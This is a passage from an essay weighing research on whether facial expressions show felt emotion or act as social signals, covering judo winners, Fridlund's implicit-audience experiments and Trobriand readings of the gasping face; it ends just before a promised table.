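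The choice of moment seems more important. In the videos, the winners most often dropped their jaws and lowered their heads. Crivelli and colleagues suggest that the fighters were exhausted, and that many looked down to straighten their uniforms before the referee formally awarded the match. If a winner looks down for eight seconds, then looks up and beams at his coach, he counts as not smiling in the video studies. But a photographer may not get a clear picture of the winner's face until he looks up, so in a photographic study that smile may be his "first expression". Sports photographers also have reasons to prefer an expressive face to a lowered head, and Matsumoto and Willingham coded only about 7% of the pictures.

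Crivelli and colleagues reply that their recordings were long enough, because 88% of the Duchenne smiles in the first study and 96% in the second appeared within four seconds. But they stopped watching after seven seconds in the first study and five in the second, so they couldn't have seen any smile that began later.

The Olympics may also produce more smiles. An Olympic medal should make a fighter happier than a national youth title, and it comes with a bigger crowd, so both theories can explain the higher rate in Athens. Matsumoto and Willingham didn't record which winners were interacting with anyone, so we can't tell from their 73% whether the winners smiled because they were happy or because they were smiling at somebody. Duchenne smiles were common soon after a big win, at least in the photographs they chose.

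### Athletes who have never seen a smile

The Athens winners could have learned how to look victorious by watching other winners. Matsumoto tried to rule this out by studying Paralympic judo, whose competitors are all blind (KALW, 2016). In *Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals* (2009), Matsumoto and Willingham compared athletes born blind, athletes who lost their sight later, and the sighted athletes from Athens. They found no differences among them in individual facial actions. Matsumoto called the correlation between blind and sighted athletes "almost perfect" in San Francisco State University's *Smiles and frowns are innate, not learned* (2009).

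Scientific American's *Blind athletes provide clues about the nature of our emotions* notes that families could have taught blind children suitable expressions by praising the right ones. It adds, reasonably, that a family can't praise an expression the child has never made. The study is therefore good evidence that people don't need to see smiles to smile at the usual times.

That is a problem for the view that people copy their expressions from those around them, which Crivelli and colleagues don't hold. They say they don't deny that smiling is universal, and they complain that textbooks wrongly attribute to Fridlund the view that facial behaviour is entirely learned. A tendency to smile *at people* could be just as inborn as a tendency to smile when happy. Blind athletes can also hear a crowd and know their coaches are nearby, so they could still be smiling at people.

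Some of the blind athletes' smiles fit the social-tool view better than the readout view. In a release from San Francisco State University, Matsumoto says that losers pushed up their lower lips, as if to control their emotions, and that many produced "social smiles". He takes this as a sign that people have an evolved system for managing emotion. But if people who have never seen a face smile for social reasons after losing, a smile can be innate without being a readout of happiness.

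### Was it the audience or the happiness?

Crivelli and colleagues compared winners who were interacting with those who weren't. In the Spanish study, all 8 Duchenne smiles came from the 32 winners who were interacting with the audience, and none from the other 23. In the international study, 23 of the 79 interacting winners gave a Duchenne smile, compared with 2 of the 40 others. Most interacting winners in both studies didn't give one. Crivelli and colleagues say the social-tool view predicts this, because it treats interaction as necessary for such smiles but not sufficient.

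The contrast is weaker for smiles in general. The researchers write that "virtually all smiles were interactive", but they counted 4 of the 13 Spanish winners who smiled as not interacting. Those four may still have been smiling at someone. The coders couldn't follow the fighters' gaze, so they counted as interaction only arm and hand gestures that went with a verbal message and that the fighter made while facing the audience.

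A bigger problem is that the audience was there throughout, so this definition of "interaction" depends on what the winner did, including gestures of triumph. A fighter who raises his fists to the crowd may well be more excited than one who quietly straightens his jacket. If so, his excitement could produce both the gesture and the smile, and the two would occur together even if the crowd had no effect on his face. Kraut and Johnston's comparison is less open to this objection because bowlers have to turn round sooner or later, whatever they feel.

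Crivelli and colleagues also tried to compare the effects of happiness and interaction statistically, using medal matches as a stand-in for greater happiness. In the international study, interacting multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by about 6, and winning a medal match multiplied them by about 2.6. They dropped the medal from their model because its effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and they concluded that interaction was the stronger predictor. The data are too thin to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 27.6 for interaction and 0.97 to 6.8 for medals, so the medal could easily matter as much as interaction or more.

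Medals are a crude measure of happiness. Neuroscience News' *Facial Expression Software Knows Which Olympic Medal Makes You Happier and Why* describes an older finding that silver medallists tend to think they almost won gold, while bronze medallists are glad to have won anything. The researchers in that article used software to read medallists' expressions in podium photographs. But they assumed that happier people smile more, which is what the field studies are supposed to test, so their results can't help us here.

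Asking people how they felt is a better approach. Between 2 and 30 minutes after their matches, twenty of the Spanish medallists rated their feelings at the moment of victory. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who had shown a Duchenne smile rated their happiness 6.3 on average, and those who hadn't rated it 5.3. The non-smilers' score is the most useful number in the study because it shows that people can be very happy in front of a crowd without smiling in the seconds after they win. That counts against the strong claim that undisguised happiness is enough to produce a smile.

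But Crivelli and colleagues go further, and treat the one-point difference as a sign that happiness doesn't predict smiling, because it wasn't statistically significant. At most seven of the twenty can have been smilers, so the comparison was unlikely to detect anything but a large difference. Its confidence interval runs from smilers being slightly less happy to their being nearly three points happier. The correlation they report between smiling and happiness, .39, is close to the top of the range that Cordaro and colleagues gave for the general link between feelings and faces.

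Everyone in both of these studies had also just won, and happiness can't predict much about who smiles when nearly everyone is happy. For the same reason, you wouldn't test whether height matters in basketball by studying only professionals, since nearly all of them are tall. Kraut and Johnston did better here, because their bowlers scored both well and badly, but they assumed that a good score made people happier. Someone enjoying an evening with friends may be about as happy after a gutter ball as after a strike.

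Company may also make people happier. A bowler who turns to cheering friends has more to be pleased about than she did a second earlier, so a readout theorist can say she smiles because she is now happier. The best evidence against this is that the gold medallists reported similar happiness whether or not they were interacting. They gave those ratings from memory, though, and may have remembered the whole ceremony as one happy event. Even so, a readout theorist would have to explain how a change in feeling too small for the winners to report could raise their smiling from 10% of the time to as much as 76%.

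Timing is also a problem for the bowling studies. A bowler facing the pins may be concentrating on whether the last one will fall. In the judo videos, Duchenne smiles took an average of about two and a half seconds to appear, and by then many bowlers will have turned round. Crivelli and colleagues themselves say that Ruiz-Belda's recordings weren't quite long enough for smiles to unfold, and that Kraut and Johnston's observations may not have been either.

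Researchers could separate the effect of the delay from that of company by watching people who bowl alone, who also turn round after a strike, but to empty seats. If they smile about as often as bowlers with friends do, the delay probably explains much of the original result, but if they hardly ever smile, the presence of friends probably explains much of it. Fridlund would expect some smiles even from people bowling alone, because they may be imagining telling someone about the strike. In *Sociality and solitary smiling*, Fridlund (1991) treated the bowling study as evidence that real company affects the faces people make in public. He then tested whether imagined company affects the faces people make alone, using a laboratory, where he could ask them how happy they felt.

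## Faces made when no one else is in the room

People smile at novels, wince when they stub a toe and scowl at bills even when they are alone. This is odd if facial displays are tools for changing what someone else does next. The readout view explains it easily, since the person felt something and the face showed it. Ekman and two colleagues raised this objection in 1990, writing that solitary expressions contradict the theories of those who see expressions "solely as social signals" (quoted in Crivelli and Fridlund).

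One possible reply is that a display can have a social purpose and still occur when nobody is around, just as a smoke alarm meant to warn people will go off in an empty house. Crivelli and Fridlund similarly argue that infants who cry when their carers are out of sight are calling for help, and that among our ancestors, young who didn't call out were more likely to die. But a cry, unlike a smile, can reach someone in another room, and fear or pain may still set off the crying.

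Fridlund's main reply is that people who are physically alone often have company in mind, which he calls an implicit audience. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, Fridlund (1991) gives examples such as talking to yourself, remembering a lost love, smiling just before you walk into the office, and pleading with a golf ball. If an implicit audience affects our faces as real company does, the faces we make alone may be as social as the ones we make in public.

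In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) asked people to imagine situations that they had enjoyed either alone or with others. Electrodes over their cheeks picked up more smiling when the imagined situation included other people. According to Fridlund, this difference remained after controlling for how happy people said they were. But someone who imagines a party may also imagine herself smiling at it, and this may make her smile. A test that didn't ask people to imagine anything would avoid this problem.

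### A friend down the hall

In his 1991 experiment, Fridlund showed 64 undergraduates a 13-minute video of babies, a dog playing with a flower, sea otters and a Steve Martin sketch. Sixteen came alone and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend of the same sex, and Fridlund divided these participants into three groups of 16. In one group, the participant and the friend watched side by side. In the other two, the participant watched alone, believing that the friend was down the hall. One group thought the friend was taking psychological tests, and the other thought the friend was watching the same video. In fact, the experimenter had taken the friend aside and explained the deception.

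Fridlund put electrodes over the muscle in each cheek that pulls up the lip corners (AU12). To stop participants from thinking about their faces, he added dummy electrodes to the head and hand and told them the equipment measured things like brain waves and heart rate. After the video, they rated how happy they had felt during it on a scale from 0 to 100. When he asked them to guess the purpose of the study, none guessed that it was about company.

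| Viewing condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Rated happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came alone, watched alone | 1.198 | 1.327 | 58.1 |
| Believed friend was taking tests | 1.283 | 1.315 | 60.8 |
| Believed friend was watching the same video | 1.441 | 1.433 | 53.6 |
| Watched beside friend | 1.453 | 1.444 | 65.4 |

The cheek readings are on a logarithmic scale, which makes the differences look small. On the original scale, people who believed a friend was watching elsewhere had typical readings about 80% higher on the left cheek and 30% higher on the right than people who came alone. They smiled about as much as people sitting next to a friend. They also gave the lowest happiness ratings of the four groups, although those differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results don't fit well with the explanation a readout theorist can give for bowlers smiling at their friends,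 which is that company cheers them up.

Fridlund concluded that people smiled more the more social the situation was. His data show one clear increase, from the two groups who weren't sharing the video with a friend to the two who were, or thought they were. People whose friend was down the hall taking tests smiled about as much as people who came alone, and their right cheeks were slightly less active.

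The fairest comparison is between the two groups who believed their friends were down the hall, because both had brought a friend and watched alone, and they differed only in what they thought the friend was doing. Those who thought the friend was watching the video smiled more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p just under 0.13), and Fridlund is cautious about it. The significant difference was between people who believed a friend was watching elsewhere and people who had come alone, who hadn't just been in a friend's company. Fridlund found no differences in smiling or happiness before the video started, which is some evidence against an effect of arriving with a friend but doesn't rule it out.

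It is also surprising that people smiled no more with a friend in the next seat than with one they believed was down the hall. This may be because Fridlund had told the pairs sitting together not to talk or look at each other. Friends who were free to nudge each other and laugh might have smiled a lot more.

Fridlund also checked whether participants were just behaving as people would expect. He described the experiment to 24 other undergraduates and asked them to predict the results. They expected more smiling from people sitting with a friend (85 out of 100) than from people who believed the friend was watching elsewhere (73), and they expected happiness to follow the same pattern. "Naturally, happier people smile more," one wrote. Five graduate students who studied faces and emotion made similar predictions. Participants acting on common ideas about smiling would therefore probably have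 produced a different result.

A defender of the readout view could say that the participants were following a display rule to smile when sharing something with a friend. Fridlund replies that this would undermine the best-known evidence for display rules, because Ekman's comparison of Americans and Japanese treated the faces of people watching alone as free of such rules. Audience effects also appear in babies too young to have learned many rules about when to smile. Jones and colleagues (1991), in *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants*, found that babies' smiling depended on whether they had an audience, and that emotion didn't seem to explain the difference.

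### How much of the smiling did company explain?

Fridlund didn't report shares of variation, but we can calculate them from his significance tests. Across all 64 people, the viewing condition accounted for about 16% of the variation in cheek activity, and rated happiness for about 5%. Among the 48 who watched alone, the viewing condition accounted for about 16% and rated happiness for about 1%, so neither factor explained most of the variation in either analysis.

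Fridlund's experiment was better suited to detecting an effect of company than an effect of happiness. He varied company between the groups but showed everyone the same video, so happiness varied only as much as people happened to react differently to it. Happiness was also harder to measure. Fridlund knew exactly which group each person was in, but participants had to sum up 13 minutes of babies, otters and comedy in one number, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. Errors like these make happiness look less important than it is.

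The sample was also small. If the true correlation between happiness and smiling were at the bottom of Cordaro and colleagues' range, a study of 48 people would fail to detect it more often than not. Fridlund acknowledges that his results don't exclude a role for emotion in either public or private faces.

Fridlund also cites a 1979 dissertation by Ancoli, who showed people three clips while they were alone: a monkey playing, an ocean scene and the dog with the flower. They gave all three the same happiness ratings, but they smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. Fridlund says that the published report of this work, which Ancoli wrote with Ekman and Friesen, left out the ocean results. He suspects that people smiled at the animals because playing is social. But a dog playing with a flower is also funny, whereas the sea is restful, and people may use the word "happy" for both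 amusement and calm. If so, the smiles could still have reflected amusement, a narrower feeling than happiness.

### Funnier films and different companions

To compare the effects of emotion and social context fairly, researchers have to vary both. In *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation*, Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995) tested Fridlund's claim that social context predicts displays better than emotion does. They varied how funny the material was, how social the situation was, and the relationship between the participant and the other viewer. They found that neither emotion nor social context was a satisfactory predictor by itself, because the strength of people's displays depended on all three factors in a complicated way.

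In *Social motives and emotional feelings as determinants of facial displays*, Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer (1999) had pairs of friends do the same task or different tasks, in the same room or different rooms, while a control group took part alone. Fridlund's experiment had not included friends who were in the same room but doing different tasks. Each participant watched two film clips, one of which produced stronger positive feelings. Jakobs and colleagues coded the participants' faces with FACS and measured their feelings and social motives. As predicted, both feelings and social motives affected smiling.

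Arvid Kappas, one of the researchers on the 1995 study, later reviewed this work in *Social regulation of emotion* (2013). He concludes that faces are associated with both emotions and social goals, and that the actual or implied presence of other people affects the association. This seems right to me as a summary of the smiling experiments, but it doesn't tell us whether emotions or social goals matter more.

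No single experiment could settle that, because the share each factor explains depends on which films and companions the researchers choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score smiling from 0 to 100 and that having a friend present always adds 10 points. If a funny clip gets 20 points more than a dull one, the choice of clip explains 80% of the variation among the four combinations of clip and company, and the friend explains 20%. If we replace the funny clip with one that gets only 5 points more than the dull one, the clip explains 20% and the friend 80%, even though the friend still adds 10 points. Fridlund's 16% and 5% likewise depend on the video and arrangements he chose, so we can't assume they apply to smiling in general.

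It is even harder to work out how much a friend's presence and the clip each affect smiling when one effect depends on the other, as Hess and colleagues found. For example, a friend's presence might add 20 points to smiling at a funny clip but none at a dull one.

### Bad smells and a green room

Comedy may be a special case, because people like to laugh together, but most people can judge a bad smell without company. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (Phaf and Rotteveel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people smelled pleasant, neutral and unpleasant odours. They made easily recognisable faces when they knew someone was observing them, and fewer when only a hidden camera was filming them. They rated the strong odours similarly in both situations.

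The odour experiment separates people's opinions from their facial expressions more clearly than the smiling studies do. People's opinions of the smells stayed about the same when they thought nobody was looking, but their faces revealed those opinions less often. If people in company were exaggerating a natural reaction, we would still expect to see it easily when they were alone. But people still made some faces in private, so the experiment doesn't show that an audience is necessary.

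A study of surprise had a different result. In *Facial Expressions in Response to a Highly Surprising Event* (Schützwohl and Reisenzein, 2011), 60 students listened to a Kafka story through soundproof headphones while the experimenter and an assistant built a small room outside the laboratory door, with bright green walls, a red office chair and a hanging light bulb. When the students opened the door, they found this room where the corridor had been. Some students saw an empty chair, others saw a stranger sitting in it, and the rest saw the friend they had brought along. A hidden camera filmed their faces.

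All 60 students said the room was unexpected, and they rated their surprise at 8.1 out of 10 on average. But only 5% showed the full surprise expression of raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. Each part appeared in only a minority of the students, whether they were alone, with a stranger or with a friend. Schützwohl and Reisenzein were also testing Darwin's idea that people raise their brows and widen their eyes to see more. Most of the students didn't respond this way, even though a room that fills your whole field of view should be an ideal occasion for it.

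Earlier experiments by Reisenzein and colleagues (2006) had similar results. They surprised people with events such as a fake computer breakdown, or their own photograph at the end of a series of portraits. Depending on the experiment, between 4% and 25% of participants showed any sign of the surprise expression, and nobody showed all three parts of the expression. Participants smiled and laughed more when the experimenter was in the room, but they did not show more surprise. Most nevertheless believed they had looked very surprised, so people may be poor judges of their own expressions.

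These results are bad for the strong readout view. A display rule can't easily explain why the students who found an empty room kept their faces still, because there was no one to hide their surprise from. The results don't help the social-tool view much either. Crivelli and Fridlund cite the green-room study as a case where surprise displays were greater with friends than with strangers or alone. That is hard to reconcile with Schützwohl and Reisenzein's conclusion that only a minority showed the components "regardless of social context". Even if some movement was a little more common with friends, most students who met a friend didn't make it.

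Schützwohl and Reisenzein had suggested in advance that a friend might encourage displays of surprise and a stranger might inhibit them, but this pattern did not appear. A defender of the social-tool view could reply that the experimenters had told the friend and the stranger to look solemn and say nothing, which gave the students little to respond to. But if the view can explain the absence of the pattern as easily as its presence, neither result is much evidence for or against it.

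### Can an imagined audience explain any face?

Critics of the social-tool view similarly complain that nobody can ever rule out an implicit audience. Fridlund anticipated this objection, and his own experiment shows the problem. The people who came alone smiled much more during the video than before it. Fridlund suggests that they may have had a friend elsewhere in mind, been reminded of someone by the video, or suspected that the experimenter was watching. Any of these may be true, but he didn't measure them. If researchers can always propose an implicit audience afterwards, no amount of solitary smiling will count as evidence against the theory.

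Crivelli and Fridlund make the problem worse by claiming that "we are never alone psychologically". Their list of possible audiences includes pets, gods, vending machines that keep your change, and ourselves. If you count as your own audience, every face you make has one. But an audience that is always present can't explain why you smile at one page of a novel and not at the next. For an implicit audience to explain a particular smile, it has to come and go, or at least vary in strength. Researchers then need a way to measure it without looking at the face.

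Fridlund replies that the theory may be untestable in extreme cases, but that experimenters can vary how social a situation is and see whether people's faces change. I think this works for a modest version of his claim, that imagined company can increase smiling. His experiment would have counted against that claim if people who believed a friend was watching elsewhere had smiled no more than people who came alone. But it didn't test the stronger claim, that people make faces alone only because they have company in mind.

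To test the stronger claim, that solitary smiles depend only on an implicit audience, researchers would have to vary what people feel while holding real and imagined company constant. They could show people clips that differ in how enjoyable they are but contain no people or animals. After each clip, and before anyone examined the recordings of their faces, viewers would report whether anyone had come to mind and whether they had thought about telling someone. The researchers could then compare clips for which a viewer reported the same amount of imagined company. Finding that people still smiled more at the clips they enjoyed more would count against the claim, while finding no difference would give it some support.

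Jakobs and colleagues came fairly close to this by varying the film and measuring social motives. They found that feelings also mattered, which is evidence against the view that only the social situation affects facial expressions. A defender of that view could reply that a more enjoyable clip makes people think more about friends they would like to share it with, perhaps without noticing. That is possible, but an imagined friend the viewer hasn't noticed is at least as hard to detect as the happiness that Fridlund won't accept as an explanation.

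## The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

Tables that translate action units into emotion words label a face with raised, drawn-together brows, wide eyes and stretched, parted lips as fear. Crivelli and Fridlund call this the gasping face. Such a table works for everyone only if the same combination means the same thing everywhere. If the gasping face means fear in Madrid and a threat on a Pacific island, a visitor to the island who relies on the table may mistake a threat for fear and try to comfort someone who is about to attack.

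Universality matters most to the classic readout view, because an inborn programme should produce the same faces everywhere. The social-tool view allows displays to be the same everywhere or to differ. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that a display could be universal without being inborn. Parents probably tickle their babies in every culture, so social laughter may develop afresh in each society from that game.

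### Ekman's matching studies

To test universality, researchers look for people who have had little chance to learn Western expressions from films or visitors. In the 1960s and 1970s, Ekman and his colleagues told the Fore of Papua New Guinea short stories about emotional events and asked them to choose the matching photograph of a face. They also asked people to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans identified the emotions in these poses with high accuracy, according to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Many psychologists took the results as proof that six emotions have universal facial expressions. The one exception was that the Fore apparently couldn't tell fearful faces from surprised ones, as Kret and Straffon (2018) note in *Reply to Crivelli et al*.

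Crivelli and Fridlund object that researchers in this tradition claimed universality whenever people did better than chance, although overall matching scores were only about 50%. They add that about 90% of people are right-handed, yet nobody calls right-handedness universal. This is a fair criticism of the word "universal", but the better-than-chance result still matters, because isolated people are unlikely to agree with Westerners half the time by accident.

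The bigger problem is that participants had to choose from a short list. Suppose the options are happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust and fear, and an observer can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated. She rules out happiness, surprise and sadness, then guesses among the other three. She will be right one time in three, twice the rate expected from blind guessing, even though she can't tell fear from anger. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which people from indigenous societies chose their own words instead. They agreed with Westerners about how pleasant and how agitated a face looked, but not about which emotion it showed.

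Asking people for their own words also has a drawback, because they may not mention an emotion they see. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, some participants described people with widened eyes as "looking". They may have been describing what the eyes were doing, and might have mentioned fear if asked what the person felt.

### What young Trobrianders chose

The Trobriand Islands lie about 200 km east of mainland Papua New Guinea, and most people there live by gardening and fishing. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) did the fieldwork for *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* on some of the more isolated islands. Crivelli had spent seven months in the archipelago, the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo had spent 21, and the team spoke Kilivila, the local language.

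In their first study, 72 children and adolescents aged 9 to 15 looked at six photographs of one young woman. Half heard emotion words ("imagine you see this girl feeling...") and pointed to the matching face. The other half heard things she might be saying, such as "back off or I will attack you", and did the same. Either group could also pick a card meaning "none of these". Everyone had first passed a practice task with pictures of local animals.

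| What participants heard | Predicted face | Chose it | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smiling | 100% | Smiling |
| Sadness | Pouting | 53% | Pouting |
| Fear | Gasping | 39% | Gasping |
| Disgust | Nose scrunching | 22% | Scowling (36%) |
| Anger | Scowling | 6% | Gasping (56%) |
| "Good afternoon, where are you going?" | Smiling | 67% | Smiling |
| "That stinks" | Nose scrunching | 56% | Nose scrunching |
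| "Help me, take care of me" | Pouting | 17% | Neutral (42%) |
| "Don't hurt me, I don't want to fight" | Gasping | 11% | Pouting (25%) |
| "Back off or I will attack you" | Scowling | 6% | Gasping (69%) |

The researchers had not expected participants to choose the gasping face most often for anger and for a threat. But participants also chose it most often for fear, so they didn't simply swap one meaning for another. They may have picked it for several unpleasant, agitated states, as we would expect from the criticism of Ekman's studies. That can't be the whole explanation, because far more chose it for the threat than for the plea not to be hurt. But choices for the plea were so scattered that they could have been random.

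The results also fit poorly with the social-tool view. On average across the predicted matches, participants chose the expected face 44% of the time for emotion words and 31% of the time for social messages. Crivelli and Fridlund's table links the gasping face with submission or retreat, but hardly any of these participants read it that way. They can reply that the table lists only possible uses, but if the gasping face can mean either "don't hurt me" or "back off", they need to predict which it will mean in a given situation.

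### Which man wants to start a fight?

The team ran a second study with new participants, 58 Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish ones of similar ages from a school in Madrid. Each saw four photographs of one man. The experimenter said that the man in the photographs was going to start a fight and attack others, and asked the participants to touch the face of the man who wanted to fight. The counts below follow from the percentages and test statistics that Crivelli and colleagues report.

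| Face chosen | Trobrianders | Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Gasping | 45 (78%) | 4 (7%) |
| Scowling | 9 (16%) | 27 (47%) |
| Nose scrunching or neutral | 4 (7%) | 27 (47%) |

The gap between 78% and 7% is far too large to be due to chance. Trobrianders from two distant islands also gave nearly identical answers, so a local fashion is an unlikely explanation. The Spaniards agreed with each other much less, and as many of them chose the nose-scrunching or neutral face as chose the scowl. Nobody asked either group about fear in this study, so the results don't show whether the Spaniards would have called the gasping face fearful, or how many Trobrianders would have.

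The question also wasn't quite about threats in Fridlund's sense, which are conditional, because the man in the story had already decided to attack. Some of the Spaniards may have thought such a man would look calm. The phrase "back off or I will attack you" in the first study is closer to Fridlund's kind of threat, and the Trobrianders chose the gasping face there too.

Each study used photographs of one white stranger, and Crivelli and colleagues accept that a small set of still Western faces may have made the task harder. Kret and Straffon argue that the photographs don't show a real gasp, in which the mouth falls open and hides most of the teeth, as in Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The people in the photographs have their lips pulled back and their teeth showing, which is closer to the bared-teeth display of other primates. Trobrianders might respond quite differently to a face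 like the one in Munch's painting.

### Witches, gargoyles and war dances

The Trobrianders' choices fit other findings from the islands. Crivelli, Jarillo and Fridlund (2016), in *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies*, report that people there associate wide-open eyes with anger or with supernatural beings. To frighten children, adults imitate evil spirits by opening their eyes wide. Carvers give flying witches huge eyes and gaping mouths for swallowing people, and Crivelli and Fridlund say such carvings go back more than a century.

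In a Trobriand myth, a dead woman returns to look after her daughter's newborn baby. Her son-in-law sees her big eyes in a dark corner and is so frightened that he spills soup on her. She takes offence and curses humanity, which is why people can no longer see the spirits of the dead. The myth is good evidence that Trobrianders find wide eyes frightening, but the woman had come to help with the baby, so her eyes weren't a threat.

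The carvings and the game of scaring children are evidence that people link this face with menace, but they don't show how often Trobrianders make it at each other in quarrels. For real confrontations, Crivelli and colleagues rely partly on older observations by the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who described threatening stares in several small-scale societies. They also mention Māori war dances, in which performers widen their eyes and stick out their tongues to intimidate an audience.

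Kret and Straffon think this evidence makes the Trobrianders look less unusual. European masons carved grimacing gargoyles to frighten off intruders, and the Greeks put Medusa's bared teeth on shields. *Revisiting Darwin's comparisons between human and non-human primate facial signals* describes an open-mouthed threat in other primates, usually made by the aggressor, that combines raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth. The human gasping face shares those movements, but the lips have a different shape. If Kret and Straffon are right, Trobrianders and Westerners differ less than it seemed, and the table that gives only "fear" for this face would be incomplete in Europe too.

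### Six million videos

The best evidence for universality comes from a much larger study. In *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, Cowen and Prasad (2021) describe how they, Keltner and others used neural networks to analyse 6 million public videos from 144 countries. Human raters labelled the faces in short clips, and a network learned to apply 16 of their labels, such as "awe" and "triumph". Other networks identified each video's subject, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers then worked out which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions.

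They found that 70% of these associations were shared across regions. For example, "triumph" faces went with sporting events and "amusement" faces with practical jokes. To check that the faces hadn't influenced how the software classified the contexts, they repeated the analysis on 3 million of the videos using only titles and descriptions. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

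The 70% measures how similar the regions are to each other, not how often a given context produces its typical face. In an invented example, "triumph" faces appear in 4% of sports videos and 1% of other videos in one region, and in 8% and 2% in another. The pattern is the same in both regions, because these faces are four times as common in sports videos, but more than 90% of sports videos in each region don't contain one.

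The study also can't show how people came to use similar faces. In Cosmos' *do facial expressions transcend culture*, Cowen says that every culture in the study had internet access, so expressions may have spread through globalisation. He adds that the researchers saw no sign of Western European expressions dominating, and he thinks that some expressions are "biologically prepared". Neighbouring regions were more alike, which suggests some cultural influence. Because the study sampled people who upload videos, it can't replace research on people who seldom see them.

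Both the readout view and the social-tool view also predict similar faces in similar contexts. Wedding guests are usually happy and surrounded by people they want to greet. Fans at a match are pleased about a goal and have other fans to celebrate with. Even someone who watches fireworks alone and uploads a video probably has viewers in mind. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of feeling from the effect of company, which Kraut and Johnston tried to do at the bowling alley.

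### Whose labels did the network learn?

Scientific American reports that English speakers in India supplied all the training labels, 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objects that the raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl". If a clip showed a Trobriand adult widening his eyes to scare a child, a rater who believes that wide eyes mean fear would label the adult as afraid, and a network trained on such ratings would probably make the same mistake.

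The worldwide pattern still holds, because the same network labelled the videos from every region. Even if "triumph" is the wrong word for a face, the researchers found that similar-looking faces appear at sporting events around the world. But the raters' categories could hide differences that mattered to the people in the videos. If people in Indonesia use two kinds of smile differently and the raters give both the same label, the network may treat them as one.

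The raters also saw the faces in their surroundings, as Barrett points out in Cosmos. They may have called a face triumphant partly because there was a stadium behind it. The network worked from the faces alone, but the surroundings may have influenced the labels it learned from.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) later avoided depending on one country's raters. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, they had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate them in their own languages, using 48 emotions and mental states. But the ratings still show what people think faces mean, which may differ from what the people in the photographs felt.

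### A less rigid basic emotion theory

Keltner and his colleagues have revised basic emotion theory. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, argue that people signal more than 20 emotions, through patterns that unfold over time and involve more than the face. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, describe one such pattern, which combines movements of the mouth and eyes with a vocal burst and an upward tilt of the head. They claim only that this pattern has "some degree of universality".

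A still photograph of a face is arguably a poor test of this version, because the Trobrianders couldn't hear the man or see what he did next. But the same objection applies to the photographs Ekman used to support the original theory. Adding sound wouldn't always make the meaning clear. Trobrianders use a high, undulating scream as a threat before fights between villages, and Crivelli and colleagues report that people also use it to announce very good news.

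The revised theory is easier to reconcile with the Trobriand results because it makes a weaker claim. If an emotion's signal depends on voice, posture, timing and context, we shouldn't expect to identify the emotion from facial action units alone.

### What observers can and can't tell us

The man in the second Trobriand study was posing for a standard collection of photographs. He wasn't about to attack anyone, and there is no reason to think he was afraid. So neither the Trobrianders nor the Spaniards were right or wrong about him. Their answers show what they associate with a face like his.

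This is useful to the social-tool view because a display can influence people only through how they interpret it. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, Westerners commonly associate broad smiles with competence, but people in Eastern cultures may associate them with naivety or incompetence. A job applicant who smiles broadly to impress an interviewer could therefore seem incompetent instead. Recognition studies can help her anticipate this, though they measure what people say about a smile rather than whom they hire.

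The matching studies can't show what a person felt while making a face. If everyone in the world recognised the gasping face as fear, it might still be a shared convention, like clutching your chest to mime a heart attack. And even if every Trobriander takes it as a threat, frightened Trobrianders may still gasp. Crivelli and Fridlund imagine a thief who creeps up to a yam house and meets its guardian spirit, and say that basic emotion theory predicts he would make a gasping face. The matching studies show only how other islanders would interpret that face if he made it. To find out whether he would make it, researchers have to watch people who are actually afraid.

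## How often a felt emotion comes with its predicted face

Frightened people seldom make the full gasping face, at least in laboratories. In a 1992 study by Tomarken and Davidson, nobody made it while watching a frightening film, and only 18% made any part of it. Spider phobics have more to be afraid of, but in a 2002 study by Vernon and Berenbaum, only a third of the highly distressed ones made any part of the face.

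Both results appear in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), a review of laboratory experiments on Ekman's six emotions. Coherence is the degree to which a felt emotion and its predicted facial movement occur together. It would be perfect if people made an emotion's face whenever they felt the emotion, and if stronger feelings came with stronger expressions.

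### Three ways to measure coherence

To measure coherence, experimenters induce an emotion, ask people how strongly they felt it, and code their facial expressions. The simplest measure is the share of people who made the predicted face, or some part of it. This shows how often the face appears, but not whether stronger feelings go with stronger expressions.

Researchers measure how closely facial expressions track felt emotion by calculating a correlation, which is 0 if emotion ratings and expressions are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. They can calculate it between people, by checking whether those who report more amusement smile more, or within one person, by checking whether she smiles more at jokes she finds funnier. Reisenzein and colleagues consider the within-person correlation the most informative measure.

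Suppose Ann and Ben hear three jokes. Ann rates them 2, 4 and 6 for funniness, and her smiles score 6, 7 and 8. Ben rates them 5, 7 and 9, but his face moves less, and his smiles score 1, 2 and 3. Each smiles more at funnier jokes, so the correlation between amusement and smiling is 1 within each person. But on average Ben was more amused than Ann (7 against 4) and smiled less (2 against 7). If we compared only their averages, we might conclude that people smile less when they are more amused.

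The table gives the range of results that Reisenzein and colleagues found.

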